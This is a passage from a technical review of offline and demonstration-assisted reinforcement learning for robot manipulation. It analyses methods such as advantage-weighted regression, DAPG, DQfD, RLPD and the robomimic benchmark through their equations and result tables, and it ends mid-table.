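Across eight environments, they varied separately how much data trained the critic and how much trained the policy. If more policy data raises the score and more critic data doesn't, the policy step is the bottleneck. The full grid took 15,488 training runs, with eight seeds per cell, and they tuned the constraint strength or N for every cell. Some of the scores, averaged over the whole grid, were:

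| Task | Critic | AWR | Gradient + cloning | Best of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Large ant maze, any goal | CRL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Large ant maze, one goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large ant maze, one goal | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm, camera images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

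The gradient method performed about as well as AWR or better in every combination of task and critic except one of the 16, the camera-based arm with IQL's critic. In most tasks, the choice of policy step mattered more than the choice of critic. In the large ant maze with one goal, the critic mattered more, since no policy step performed well with the SARSA critic.

In the goal-reaching ant maze, more policy data helped AWR more than better critic data did at every temperature tested. The gradient method depended on policy data when the cloning term was strong and on critic data when it was weak. At an intermediate strength, the method did well with only 100,000 transitions.

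Park and colleagues give three reasons for AWR's weakness. First, it can only produce mixtures of recorded actions, whereas a gradient can move the policy slightly beyond them to a better action. Second, it learns from few examples. In the gripper state at β = 0.2, 94% of the weight falls on the 10% of transitions in which the operator went lower first, and by the usual formula for effective sample size the policy learns as if it had 11% of the data. On Park and colleagues' smallest dataset, AWR at a low temperature overfitted badly. Third, all its weights are positive, so an expressive network can memorize every recorded action. Kozakowski and colleagues proved this reduction to cloning.

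Their advice that practitioners never use weighted cloning is broader than their results support. The large gaps come from exploratory datasets of 10 million transitions, which contain many different actions, so the critic's gradient is informative and most recorded actions are not worth copying. On the kitchen and Hopper tasks the difference is small. The study covers only continuous actions, and its scores, like those in the EMaQ and BRAC comparisons, benefit from tuning in the simulator.

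Following the gradient also means relying on the critic's values for actions outside the dataset, which IQL was designed to avoid. The risk is smaller here than in the BCQ experiments because the critic is already trained. An overrated action can still mislead the policy, but the error doesn't feed back into the critic through the Bellman target.

Park and colleagues also found a limit that none of these policy steps address. They continued training IQL online on six D4RL tasks and measured how far its actions were from those of an expert. The distance often stayed flat on states like those in the dataset but shrank on states the policy itself reached. The distance on the states it reached best predicted performance. In two tests, data from a noisier expert, which covered more states, generally gave better results than cleaner data. Shifting each action slightly along the critic's gradient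 while the policy ran also helped on many tasks, with no further training.

IQL's critic has remained in use even where its original policy step, AWR, has been replaced. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the two together. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) lists AWR and the gradient method as alternative ways of getting a policy from IQL's critic, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) describes the critic, with τ typically 0.7, as background to its one-step flow policies. FQL, FAN and Q-Flow, from the previous section, all train their policies with gradients of learned values, as Park and colleagues recommend. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) takes up the same question as Park and colleagues, leaving the underlying algorithm's critic training unchanged and studying only how the actor improves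 on the data.

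## DAPG: demonstrations inside online reinforcement learning

An online learner needs less protection from its critic's errors than an offline learner, but often it never finds a good action. In the can task, an arm that moves at random will almost never lift the can and drop it in the bin, so every reward it sees is 0 and it has nothing to learn from.

Demonstrations can help the learner find its first rewards, but they may later hold it back, because the aim is to do better than the demonstrator. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) proposed *demonstration-augmented policy gradient* (DAPG), in which the learner follows the demonstrations closely at first and a little less after every round of practice.

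### The demonstration term and its decay

DAPG builds on the *natural policy gradient* (NPG), an online method that learns only from the current policy's own attempts. In each iteration the policy makes a batch of attempts, and the program estimates the advantage of every action it took. It then computes

g = average of ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s,a),

where ∇ log π(a|s) is the change to the network's weights that makes action a more likely. Actions that worked out better than average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

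NPG also controls the size of each update. It uses the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in its weights θ, and takes the step

Δθ = √(δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g.

ΔθᵀFΔθ equals δ for any g, so each update moves the policy a KL divergence of about δ/2 from its previous version. Over many updates, the policy can still move any distance from where it began.

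DAPG uses the demonstrations twice. First it trains the policy by behavior cloning, so that online reinforcement learning starts from roughly sensible movements. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the cloned policies usually failed on their own. In a hammering task, the cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. What the policy learned from the demonstrations about hitting the nail is of little use until it can hold the hammer, and reinforcement learning may overwrite it by then.

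DAPG therefore keeps the demonstrations in the gradient during practice:

g = Σ (own attempts) ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s,a) + Σ (demonstrations) ∇ log π(a|s) · w,

w = λ₀ · λ₁ᵏ · (largest advantage in the current batch),

where k counts the iterations, λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.95. The second sum is the gradient of behavior cloning. With w = 0 the method is ordinary NPG, and with a very large constant w it is cloning.

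The natural weight for a demonstrated action would be its advantage under the current policy. Estimating that would take extra attempts from the demonstrated states, so DAPG gives every demonstrated action the same weight w, which starts at a tenth of the largest advantage in the batch. Unlike AWR, DAPG therefore counts good and clumsy demonstrations equally. Because w is proportional to the largest advantage, the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the update. If the reward for landing the can were 100 instead of 1, both sums would grow a hundredfold and the step would stay the same.

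The weight halves about every 13.5 iterations:

| Iteration k | 0 | 14 | 30 | 52 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w as a share of the largest advantage | 10% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

Rajeswaran and colleagues justify the decay by assuming that early in training the demonstrated actions are at least as good as the policy's own, and that near the end the policy is about as good as the demonstrator. By that point, a pull toward the demonstrations would bias the policy. A fixed penalty, such as TD3+BC's, never removes this bias.

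The schedule, however, depends on the iteration count and not on how well the policy is doing. If learning to pick up the hammer took 100 iterations, the guidance on hitting the nail would have almost vanished by the time it became useful. Rajeswaran and colleagues report that performance was not very sensitive to λ₀ and λ₁, but DAPG needed at most 55 iterations on each of their four tasks.

### A simulated hand with 24 joints

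The experiments used a simulation of Adroit, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The policy read the positions of the joints, the object and the target, and set a desired angle for each joint. The four tasks were to carry a ball to a target, turn a pen in the hand to a given orientation, undo a latch and open a door, and drive a nail into a board with a hammer.

The researchers collected 25 successful demonstrations for each task. A person wearing a sensor glove and a virtual reality headset controlled the simulated hand. The researchers added small random disturbances to the joints during recording so that the data would include some recoveries from error. People found the pen task too difficult without a sense of touch, so a program trained by reinforcement learning supplied those demonstrations.

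DAPG received only a *sparse* reward for completing the task. For comparison, the researchers trained NPG from scratch with the same sparse reward and with a *shaped* one, which uses human knowledge of how to do the task to give partial credit along the way. The table gives the hours of robot motion each method needed to reach 90% success.

| Task | DAPG, sparse | NPG, shaped | NPG, sparse | Speedup over shaped NPG |
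|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the ball | 5.8 | 98 | never | 17× |
| Hammer the nail | 6.1 | 50 | never | 8× |
| Open the door | 4.7 | 16.2 | never | 3.5× |
| Turn the pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 | 29× |

The paper's headline gain of up to 30 times matches its results for the pen task, but Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute it to the ball task, where their numbers show a gain of 17 times. Their claim that training takes under five hours holds for only two of the four tasks. They calculated the hours by multiplying the number of iterations by 200 attempts of two seconds each, which leaves out the time a physical robot would spend putting the ball back.

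DDPG could not learn these tasks even with shaped rewards and considerable tuning. DDPGfD, which adds demonstrations to DDPG, performed far worse than DAPG on all four. The comparison does not isolate the effect of how each method uses demonstrations, because DDPG itself struggled with this hand.

Policies trained from scratch also moved strangely, for example holding the hammer in an unnatural grip and unlatching the door with an odd twist of the wrist. DAPG's movements looked more human, although the researchers judged this from videos and did not measure it. They tested robustness on the ball task by changing the ball's mass and size after training, and DAPG's policy coped with a much wider range than the policy trained from scratch. When they also varied the ball during training, NPG with shaped rewards failed to learn in a comparable time, while DAPG succeeded and became even more robust.

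Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the difference to the human strategies in the demonstrations. But the two policies also had different rewards, so part of the difference may come from a shaped reward that suited one particular ball.

### Physical robots and unfamiliar starting points

Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested DAPG on hardware in *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their main robot was a three-fingered claw with nine joints that cost less than $2,500 to build. Its tasks were to turn a valve by 180 degrees, flip a box and, when mounted on an arm, pull open a door. A motor attached to each object measured its angle and returned it to its starting position after each attempt. The rewards gave credit for partial progress.

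For each task, a person guided the fingers by hand through 20 demonstrations, which were slow and far from optimal. The researchers counted a task as learned when the policy succeeded in ten out of ten test runs. Learning the valve task took 7.4 hours from scratch and 3.0 hours with DAPG, and the box task took 4.1 and 1.5 hours. The door task took 15.6 hours from scratch, but the paper gives no DAPG time. The speedup of about 2.5 times on the valve and box is much smaller than the speedup with the simulated hand, perhaps because these tasks could be learned from scratch.

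On the valve, DAPG's policy tolerated changes in the starting angle better than the policy trained from scratch, but it was less tolerant of noise in its observations and actions. The robustness seen in simulation therefore did not extend to every kind of disturbance.

*Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (Arunachalam, Silwal and colleagues, 2022) reports a comparison that helps separate the effect of DAPG's decaying demonstration term from the effect of starting with a cloned policy. The tests used a simulated four-fingered hand and ten demonstrations for each of three tasks. Cloning alone failed on all three. Cloning followed by PPO, with no demonstration term, did about as well as DAPG. PPO from a random start matched DAPG on spinning a knob but could not rotate a cube on the palm. In these tests, most of the gain came from starting with a cloned policy. However, the rewards rose steadily as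 the object neared its target, which also guided the policy after cloning. The demonstration term may matter more when the only reward comes at the end.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor*, Jain, Abbess and colleagues (2022) tested a DAPG policy outside the region its demonstrations covered. In a pilot study on the simulated ball task, they trained DAPG for 100 iterations with the original demonstrations, all of which came from a region of the table 0.3 meters wide. The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time inside that region and 69% of the time in a space 0.5 meters wide. They later define the larger space as only the area outside the smaller one. If the 69% includes starts inside the smaller region, the success rate outside it was below 69%.

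The policy had also been trained online only in the narrow region, so the demonstrations were not the only limit. When Jain and colleagues trained it online in the wider space, it passed 95% there, but only after more than 200 iterations.

To find out which extra demonstrations would help, they then trained a policy in the wider space, ran it from 1,000 starting positions, and recorded new *corrective* demonstrations for the cases where it did worst. They trained a second policy on the combined set. This resembles DAgger but collects all the corrections in one round. The table gives success rates in the wider space, in percent.

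| Demonstrations | 200 iterations | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 from the narrow region | 1.1 | 21.2 | 88.0 |
| 10 narrow, 20 random from outside | 7.0 | 36.0 | 93.9 |
| 10 narrow, 20 corrective | 66.6 | 92.7 | 99.3 |
| 20 narrow, 10 random from outside | 3.2 | 59.4 | 99.2 |
| 20 narrow, 10 corrective | 2.7 | 55.8 | 100.0 |

Corrective demonstrations made no difference unless they outnumbered the original ones, in which case the difference was large. They also doubled the training, because a first policy had to be trained just to reveal the failures. With DAPG's published constants, the demonstration term is negligible by iteration 200, so the policy in the first row must have improved from 1% to 88% almost entirely through practice.

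### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

DAPG discards each batch of attempts after one update. *Off-policy* algorithms such as DDPG, SAC and Q-learning keep past transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly, regardless of how they were collected. The obvious way to use demonstrations with these algorithms is to add them to the buffer.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, did this for Atari games and found that it was not enough. Their method, DQfD, first trains for 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone. Plain Q-learning would fail in this phase because of extrapolation error. DQfD therefore adds a *large-margin loss*,

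max over a of [Q(s,a) + m(a)] − Q(s, demonstrated a),

where m(a) is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the operator closed the gripper, and the critic values closing at 0.30 and going lower at 0.40. The loss is (0.40 + 0.8) − 0.30 = 0.90, and it falls to 0 only when closing scores at least 0.8 more than going lower. Like CQL, it works by pushing down the values of actions the data do not contain. DQfD also trains on returns over ten steps, which carry a reward back along a demonstration faster, and applies a small penalty to large network weights.

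When the agent then starts to play, its new transitions gradually replace its old ones in the buffer, but the demonstrations stay permanently and the margin loss still applies to them. DQfD samples a transition more often when the critic's error on it is large, with a bonus for demonstrations, so the share of demonstrations in training adjusts automatically.

For each of 42 games, one person played between three and twelve episodes, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with a strong version of Q-learning that had no demonstrations:

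- DQfD scored higher over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the other method took 83 million steps on average to catch up.
- DQfD beat the best human episode in 14 games, while pure imitation did worse than the demonstrator in all 42.
- In 11 games, DQfD had the best score published up to then. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it reached 40,908 against a previous best of 15,807.

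In the two games tested, removing the margin loss made the agent start with much lower scores and improve more slowly. Two earlier methods that only put demonstrations in the buffer also did clearly worse in those games.

DQfD keeps its imitation loss throughout training, but this did not restrict the agent to human play. In Road Runner, Q-learning agents usually score in a way that differs greatly from human play. DQfD had only 5,574 transitions from that game, with a top human score of 20,200, yet it outscored plain Q-learning for 36 million steps and matched it afterward. The loss applies only to demonstrated states, so it does not directly affect the agent in other states.

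In the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, DQfD sampled the demonstrations more often as training went on. Hester and colleagues attribute this to the agent reaching new screens where the demonstrations became useful again. DAPG's demonstration weight, which halves every 13.5 iterations, would have shrunk just as that happened. The decay may have done no harm in DAPG because its tasks last only two seconds, so a policy soon encounters every part of them. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) later used DQfD in a setting where the program also had to learn the reward from people's judgments.

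DDPGfD adapts the idea to continuous actions by adding the demonstrations to DDPG's replay buffer, again with prioritized sampling and multi-step returns. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017) tested it on insertion tasks with a robot arm. DDPGfD learned almost as well from sparse rewards as from shaped ones, and usually needed a half to a quarter of the steps that the demonstrators took to insert the object. It could learn to insert a clip from a single human demonstration, and it learned the task on a physical arm. A few months later it failed on the Adroit hand, which shows how much such results depend on the robot.

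### Cloning only where the critic agrees

A third approach keeps a cloning loss but lets the critic switch it off, state by state. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) calls this a *Q-filter*. The loss is

Σ ‖π(s) − a‖² · 1[Q(s,a) > Q(s,π(s))],

where a is the demonstrated action and the last factor is 1 if the critic prefers a to the actor's own choice and 0 otherwise. If the operator closed the gripper (0.30) and the actor wants to go lower (0.40), the cloning loss disappears in that state and remains wherever the operator still looks better. Guidance on hitting the nail would therefore last until the critic judged that the policy could do better, however long that took.

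On fixed data this filter would be dangerous, because it removes the cloning loss wherever the critic overrates an unseen action, which is where an offline learner most needs it. Online, the actor goes lower, the result updates the critic, and if the 0.40 was wrong the cloning loss comes back.

The filter is only as good as the critic, which is poor early in training. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) drops the cloning loss only if the critic's value for the actor's action exceeds its value for the operator's by more than a fraction ε of the actor's value. With ε = 0.3, the actor's 0.40 is reduced to 0.28, which is below the operator's 0.30, so cloning continues.

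The 2017 work also started some training episodes from states partway through a demonstration, for instance with the can already above the bin, where the reward is only a few steps away. This requires a simulator that can restore any state.

### RLPD: old data with no cloning term

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) drops both the cloning loss and the pretraining. Its method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), starts from an untrained policy and runs SAC with the old data in a second buffer, without rewarding the policy for resembling that data.

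Simply adding old data to SAC worked badly, and on complex tasks the critic's values diverged. RLPD relies on three changes.

*Equal sampling.* Half of every training batch comes from the old data and half from the learner's own experience. If the learner instead started with a single buffer of a million old transitions, only about 1% of a batch would be new after 10,000 steps of practice. Ball and colleagues found that filling the buffer this way with mediocre data helped at the start but limited final performance.

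*A bounded critic.* RLPD applies layer normalization inside the critic, which fixes the length of the vector ψ(s,a) that enters the last layer. If w is that layer's weight vector, then

|Q(s,a)| = |wᵀ relu(ψ(s,a))| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ψ(s,a)‖ ≤ ‖w‖,

because the relu function only sets negative numbers to 0 and the normalized length is at most 1. The bound holds for every action, including those far from any data. It does not make the values right, since a worthless action can still look as good as the best recorded one. But no action can look a thousand times better, so the errors stop feeding on themselves.

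Without pretraining, RLPD has to learn from the old data quickly, so it updates the critic many times for each action it takes. That encourages overfitting, which RLPD counters with an ensemble of ten critics. Each target uses the lowest estimate from a random subset of one or two of them.

Ball and colleagues compared RLPD with the best earlier method on each of three groups of tasks, 21 tasks in all, with ten seeds. RLPD matched or beat the earlier method in every group, and typically caught up within about 10,000 steps of practice. On opening a door with the Adroit hand, it scored 2.5 times the best published result. It effectively solved all six ant mazes with less than a third of the practice that earlier methods had received.

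A method without a cloning term is tested hardest when it has only a few narrow demonstrations. Given only the 22 human trajectories among the 500 in the Adroit data, RLPD still did better than earlier methods had. Without layer normalization, it made no progress on any of the tasks.

ReBRAC also uses layer normalization, yet it scored poorly without its actor penalty. RLPD has no such penalty and succeeds because it can collect new experience in the environment. Layer normalization keeps the critic's errors small enough for that experience to correct them, but offline training provides no new experience. Ball and colleagues confirmed this by filling the batches entirely with old data, and RLPD did not work as an offline method.

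RLPD still needs some tuning. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard safeguard, hurt its performance in the large ant maze and on a humanoid, and a bonus for random behavior hurt it on some sparse-reward tasks. Because RLPD starts untrained, it initially performed worse than methods that train offline first, although those methods then improved less. On a physical robot, the early, nearly random attempts are also the most likely to break something.

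### Pretraining and learned priors since 2025

Whether to train offline before practicing remains open. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an offline phase back to RLPD. The learner makes a million updates on the old data, spends 25,000 interaction steps on an intermediate phase, and then practices normally for 275,000 steps. The total of 300,000 interaction steps equals what RLPD used in the ant mazes, so the method needs more computation but no more interaction.

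In *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation*, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue against using fixed datasets because a policy that follows a model of old data inherits the limits of whoever produced the data. Their method, B2PD, uses no demonstrations. It learns a *behavior prior*, a model of sensible actions, from the agent's own replay buffer as it trains.

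The prior is a variational autoencoder like BCQ's, with an extra term that pushes the actions it generates toward higher critic values. At each update it proposes ten actions, and the critic picks the best, ã. The actor's usual objective then gains a pull toward ã with weight

ζ = max(Q(s,ã) − Q(s,π(s)), 0) / (average of that quantity over the batch).

If the prior's best action scores 0.10 higher than the actor's and the average gain in the batch is 0.05, the weight is 2. If the actor's action scores higher, the weight is 0. This is a graded form of the Q-filter that uses generated actions instead of demonstrated ones. The critic shapes the proposals, selects among them and sets the weight, so an action whose value it overestimates can get through all three steps. Only trying the action in practice can reveal the error.

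Gao and colleagues added B2PD to SAC and to TD3 and trained each version for two million steps with ten seeds. The table gives average returns on five of the seven robots in their main test.

| Robot | SAC | SAC + B2PD | TD3 | TD3 + B2PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,672 | 13,386 | 8,259 | 12,877 |
| Ant | 3,906 | 5,536 | 5,697 | 6,632 |
| Hopper | 2,552 | 3,175 | 3,216 | 3,321 |
| Walker2d | 4,419 | 5,568 | 4,008 | 5,247 |
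| Humanoid | 4,892 | 5,276 | 5,003 | 7,359 |

Across all seven tasks, the average improvement was 22.2% for SAC and 26.1% for TD3. The other two tasks involve balancing a pendulum, and SAC was already near the maximum on both, which lowers its average. The gains on Hopper are within the reported uncertainty for both algorithms. The comparison included only methods that learn without demonstrations, and all these robots receive a reward at every step. B2PD can only generate variations on what the agent has already tried, so on a task like Adroit's ball, where NPG with a sparse reward never succeeded, its buffer might hold nothing worth imitating.

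## The robomimic study: offline reinforcement learning against cloning on human demonstrations

DAPG's demonstrations came mostly from people, but most tests of the purely offline methods in earlier sections used data from trained policies. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues compared offline reinforcement learning with cloning on human demonstrations. Plain cloning matched or beat BCQ and CQL on every human dataset except a few for the simplest task.

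### Tasks, operators and algorithms

The study uses five simulated tasks. In Lift, an arm raises a small cube. Can is the task described in the first section. In Square, the arm fits a square nut over a rod. Transport needs two arms, one of which takes a hammer out of a closed container and hands it to the other. In Tool Hang, the arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it. The researchers also built physical versions of Lift, Can and Tool Hang, but trained only one cloning method on them. The comparison with offline reinforcement learning therefore comes entirely from simulation.

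The simulated data come from three sources:

- *Machine-generated* data exist only for Lift and Can. The researchers trained SAC on each task, saved the policy at regular intervals and recorded 300 attempts by each saved version. Most versions never succeeded, while the last few succeeded 70% to 80% of the time.
- One experienced operator supplied the *single-expert* data, usually 200 demonstrations per task.
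- Two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators supplied the *six-operator* data, 50 demonstrations each. They steered the simulated arms with smartphones while watching a video stream.

Two of the six algorithms, BCQ and CQL, are familiar. Three others are forms of cloning. Plain cloning takes only the current state as input and, on human data, outputs a mixture of five Gaussians, so it can represent both a left-hand and a right-hand approach. Recurrent cloning adds a network with a memory that resets every ten steps, or half a second. Hierarchical cloning uses one network to propose a state for the robot to reach shortly and a recurrent network to choose the actions that lead there. The sixth algorithm, IRIS, adds a critic to hierarchical cloning. It proposes several target states, and a value function trained with BCQ picks among them.

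The reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, and only BCQ, CQL and IRIS use it. Every 50 epochs during training, the researchers tested the policy on 50 attempts at the task in the simulator. For each of three random seeds, they kept the best of the 40 resulting success rates. The table gives the average over the seeds, in percent, for policies given object positions directly.

| Dataset | Cloning | Recurrent cloning | Hierarchical cloning | IRIS | BCQ | CQL |
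|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine-generated | 65.3 | 70.7 | 47.3 | 96.0 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Can, machine-generated | 64.7 | 68.7 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Can, single expert | 95.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Square, single expert | 78.7 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 52.7 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
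| Can, paired success and failure | 64.0 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 75.3 | 44.7 | 6.0 |

BCQ worked as intended on the machine-generated data, where it had to pick out the rare good attempts. On human data, it fell further behind cloning as the tasks got harder. Policies that learned from camera images showed the same pattern. BCQ beat cloning on machine-generated Lift, 88.7% to 79.3%, and lost on six-operator Square, 17.3% to 46.0%.

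On Square, Mandlekar and colleagues trained first on 100 demonstrations by the two experienced operators and then added 100 by the two inexperienced ones. Plain cloning's success rate fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, since it copied the clumsy demonstrations too, and BCQ's fell further, from 32.0% to 15.3%. Recurrent cloning improved the most, from 66.0% to 73.3%, and hierarchical cloning rose from 61.3% to 65.3%. Both improved without using the rewards, even though mixed human data ought to favor a method that can tell good demonstrations from bad ones.

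### Two demonstrations from every starting point

The last row of the table comes from a test that should have been easy for BCQ and CQL. One experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions in the can task. In one, the operator put the can in the correct bin. In the other, the operator picked it up in much the same way and tossed it out of the robot's reach.

A policy that copied this dataset perfectly would fail half the time, but the rewards clearly separate the successes from the failures. With γ = 0.99, if the can lands in the bin 50 steps after the demonstrations diverge, the good continuation has a discounted return of 0.61 and the toss has a return of 0. A learner that discarded the failures would still have 100 good demonstrations, and recurrent cloning reached 97.3% success on a set of that size from the single expert.

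BCQ reached only 44.7% and CQL 6.0%. IRIS did best at 75.3%, about five points above hierarchical cloning, so its critic learned something useful from the rewards, but far less than it could have.

### Which explanations the design can separate

The most direct evidence about BCQ's failure is in an appendix, where Mandlekar and colleagues replaced BCQ's action sampler with one that had the same architecture and learning rate as their plain cloning policy. The two methods then differed only in how they picked an action when controlling the arm. Cloning took a random action from the sampler, while BCQ took the sampled action with the highest critic score.

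| Dataset | Cloning | BCQ with the matched sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Can, single expert | 95.3 | 32.0 |
| Square, single expert | 78.7 | 22.7 |
| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 12.0 |
| Square, six operators | 52.7 | 4.0 |

Selection by the critic was therefore much worse than random selection, which rules out a weak model of the operators as the main cause. The amount of selection probably made the damage worse, because BCQ in this study executed the best of 100 sampled actions. By the formula in the BCQ section, this can move the policy up to 3.62 nats from the sampler. An action that the sampler produces once in a thousand draws can then be chosen at about one step in ten, or about 11 times in a typical single-expert demonstration of the can task, which lasts 116 steps.

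The perturbation network did even more harm. It can shift each component of an action by at most 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, yet turning it on cut BCQ's success on single-expert Can from 88.7% to 8.0%. It usually helped on the machine-generated data. SAC explores randomly, so its data covers many slightly different actions in similar states, whereas a careful operator's demonstrations give the critic little information about actions near the recorded ones.

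None of this explains why the critic was so bad on human data, and several properties of that data could be responsible.

**Memory.** People's actions can depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current state, which makes their behavior *non-Markovian*. For example, an operator who has just missed a grasp may back off and try from the other side. The benefit of a recurrent network supports this explanation. On single-expert Transport, it raised cloning's success rate from 17.3% to 71.3%, but it added only 4 to 5 points on the machine-generated data, which came from policies without memory. Missing information about motion does not seem to explain the benefit, because adding the gripper's velocities to the state cut recurrent cloning's success on Square from 84.0% to 42.7%. The researchers suspect that the policy overfitted to the extra inputs.

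Memory explains the gap between plain and recurrent cloning, but it cannot by itself explain why BCQ lost to plain cloning, which has no memory either. IRIS and hierarchical cloning provide a cleaner comparison, because both have a recurrent policy and only IRIS has a critic. The critic raised results by 49 points on machine-generated Lift, but lowered them by 8 on six-operator Square and 19 on single-expert Tool Hang. On these two human datasets, the critic hurt performance even though the policy had memory. However, the critic in IRIS received only the current state, and the study has no recurrent critic, so it cannot show whether giving the critic memory would help.

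Offline reinforcement learning may have lost to cloning because the data contained too few failures. The single expert's 200 can demonstrations all succeeded, so the critic had no failed attempts to learn from. The paired test added 100 failures and BCQ still lost, which counts against this explanation. But in all of those failures the demonstrator grasped the can well and then deliberately tossed it, so the critic still had no examples of a grasp that slips or a nut that misses the rod.

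Sparse rewards cannot be the whole cause, since the machine-generated data had the same binary reward and BCQ did well on it. They may matter more when tasks are long and every demonstration succeeds, because returns then differ only through the discount. On Can, the experienced pair took 143 steps on average and the inexperienced pair 304. At γ = 0.99, the value the study used for CQL, this gives starting-state values of 0.24 and 0.05. Whole demonstrations therefore differ clearly, but the critic has to rank single actions, and delaying success by one step changes the value by only 1%. On Transport, where even the expert needed 469 steps, the starting value is less than 0.01. The study did not include a run with graded rewards on the human data, which would have tested this.

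CQL's low scores are weak evidence of how it would perform if well tuned. The researchers tuned the other methods on human data from Square and Transport, but did most of CQL's tuning on machine-generated Lift data because CQL performed so badly on the harder tasks. CQL was also sensitive to its learning rate, and a rate ten times smaller cut its success on single-expert Lift from 92.7% to 21.3%. BCQ received a broad search on human data, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for its results.

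The machine-generated Can dataset is also larger, with 585,000 transitions, about 25 times as many as the single expert's 200 demonstrations contain. The study tested smaller human datasets only with recurrent cloning, so it can't separate the effect of having more data from the effect of whether a person or a machine produced it.

### What the best checkpoint hides

Keeping the best of 40 test results takes 2,000 simulator attempts per training run, ten times the number of demonstrations in a typical single-expert dataset. For cloning on single-expert data, Mandlekar and colleagues also tested two selection rules that need no simulator.

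| Task and method | Lowest validation loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, cloning | 20.0 | 65.3 | 78.7 |
| Square, recurrent cloning | 7.3 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Transport, cloning | 0.0 | 11.3 | 17.3 |
| Transport, recurrent cloning | 4.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |

The validation loss measures how well the policy predicts actions in demonstrations it did not train on. It was lowest after 100 to 300 epochs, long before the policy performed well, and success often kept rising while the loss got worse. Holding out 30% of the data instead of 10% did not help. With 30% held out, the recurrent policy with the lowest loss succeeded on Square 2.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the best one.

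Part of the best checkpoint's advantage is luck. If a policy's true success rate were 50% at all 40 checkpoints, and each checkpoint were tested independently with 50 attempts, the best result would average about 65%. Plain cloning scored 64.0% on the paired test, so it may have simply copied good and bad demonstrations equally often. By the same arithmetic, a steady success rate of about 30% would produce BCQ's 44.7%.

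Scoring each method by its best checkpoint also hides instability, because a method that peaks early and then collapses gets the same score as one that reaches the same peak and stays there. Earlier sections described critics that diverged late in training, so this rule could well overstate the performance of BCQ and CQL more than that of cloning. Cloning's lead would then be larger in practice, but the published results cannot confirm this because the study reports the last checkpoint only for cloning.

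The researchers tested only the last checkpoint on the physical arm, 30 times per task. Recurrent cloning succeeded on 96.7% of attempts at Lift, 73.3% at Can and 3.3% at Tool Hang.

### Flow policies and action sequences on the same data

Five years later, offline reinforcement learning no longer ruins a cloned policy on the six-operator data. *RoMAN-Flow* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first clones a policy from the operators' demonstrations, then improves it with IQL's critic and advantage-weighted regression. Three changes are relevant to the explanations above.

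The policy chooses a *chunk* of ten actions at once and executes all of them before observing again. Each chunk covers half a second of the operator's intended movement, so the policy relies less on memory to continue what it started.

The policy is a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network that turns a recorded chunk into Gaussian noise and back. Because it is invertible, it can compute the exact probability of any recorded chunk. Weighted regression needs this probability, which the diffusion and flow-matching policies of earlier sections can't provide without heavy computation. As in AWR, the policy learns only from recorded actions, so even if the critic's scores were random, it would still copy the operators but weight their actions wrongly.

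The third change carries the reward back faster. The critic estimates a value for every initial part of a chunk, so its target can include up to ten real rewards before it relies on an estimate. Wang and colleagues also replace part of that estimate with the return G that followed in the recording:

r + γ[λG + (1 − λ)V(s′)],

where λ rises from near 0 for the trajectories with the lowest returns to 0.15 for those with the highest. Their discount is 0.997. For an average six-operator Square demonstration of 269 steps, the reward is then worth 0.45 at the start, instead of 0.07 at γ = 0.99.

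The table compares success rates on the six-operator data for policies that learn from camera images. SERNF, another 2026 method, combines a simpler normalizing flow with TD3+BC. Its scores come from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
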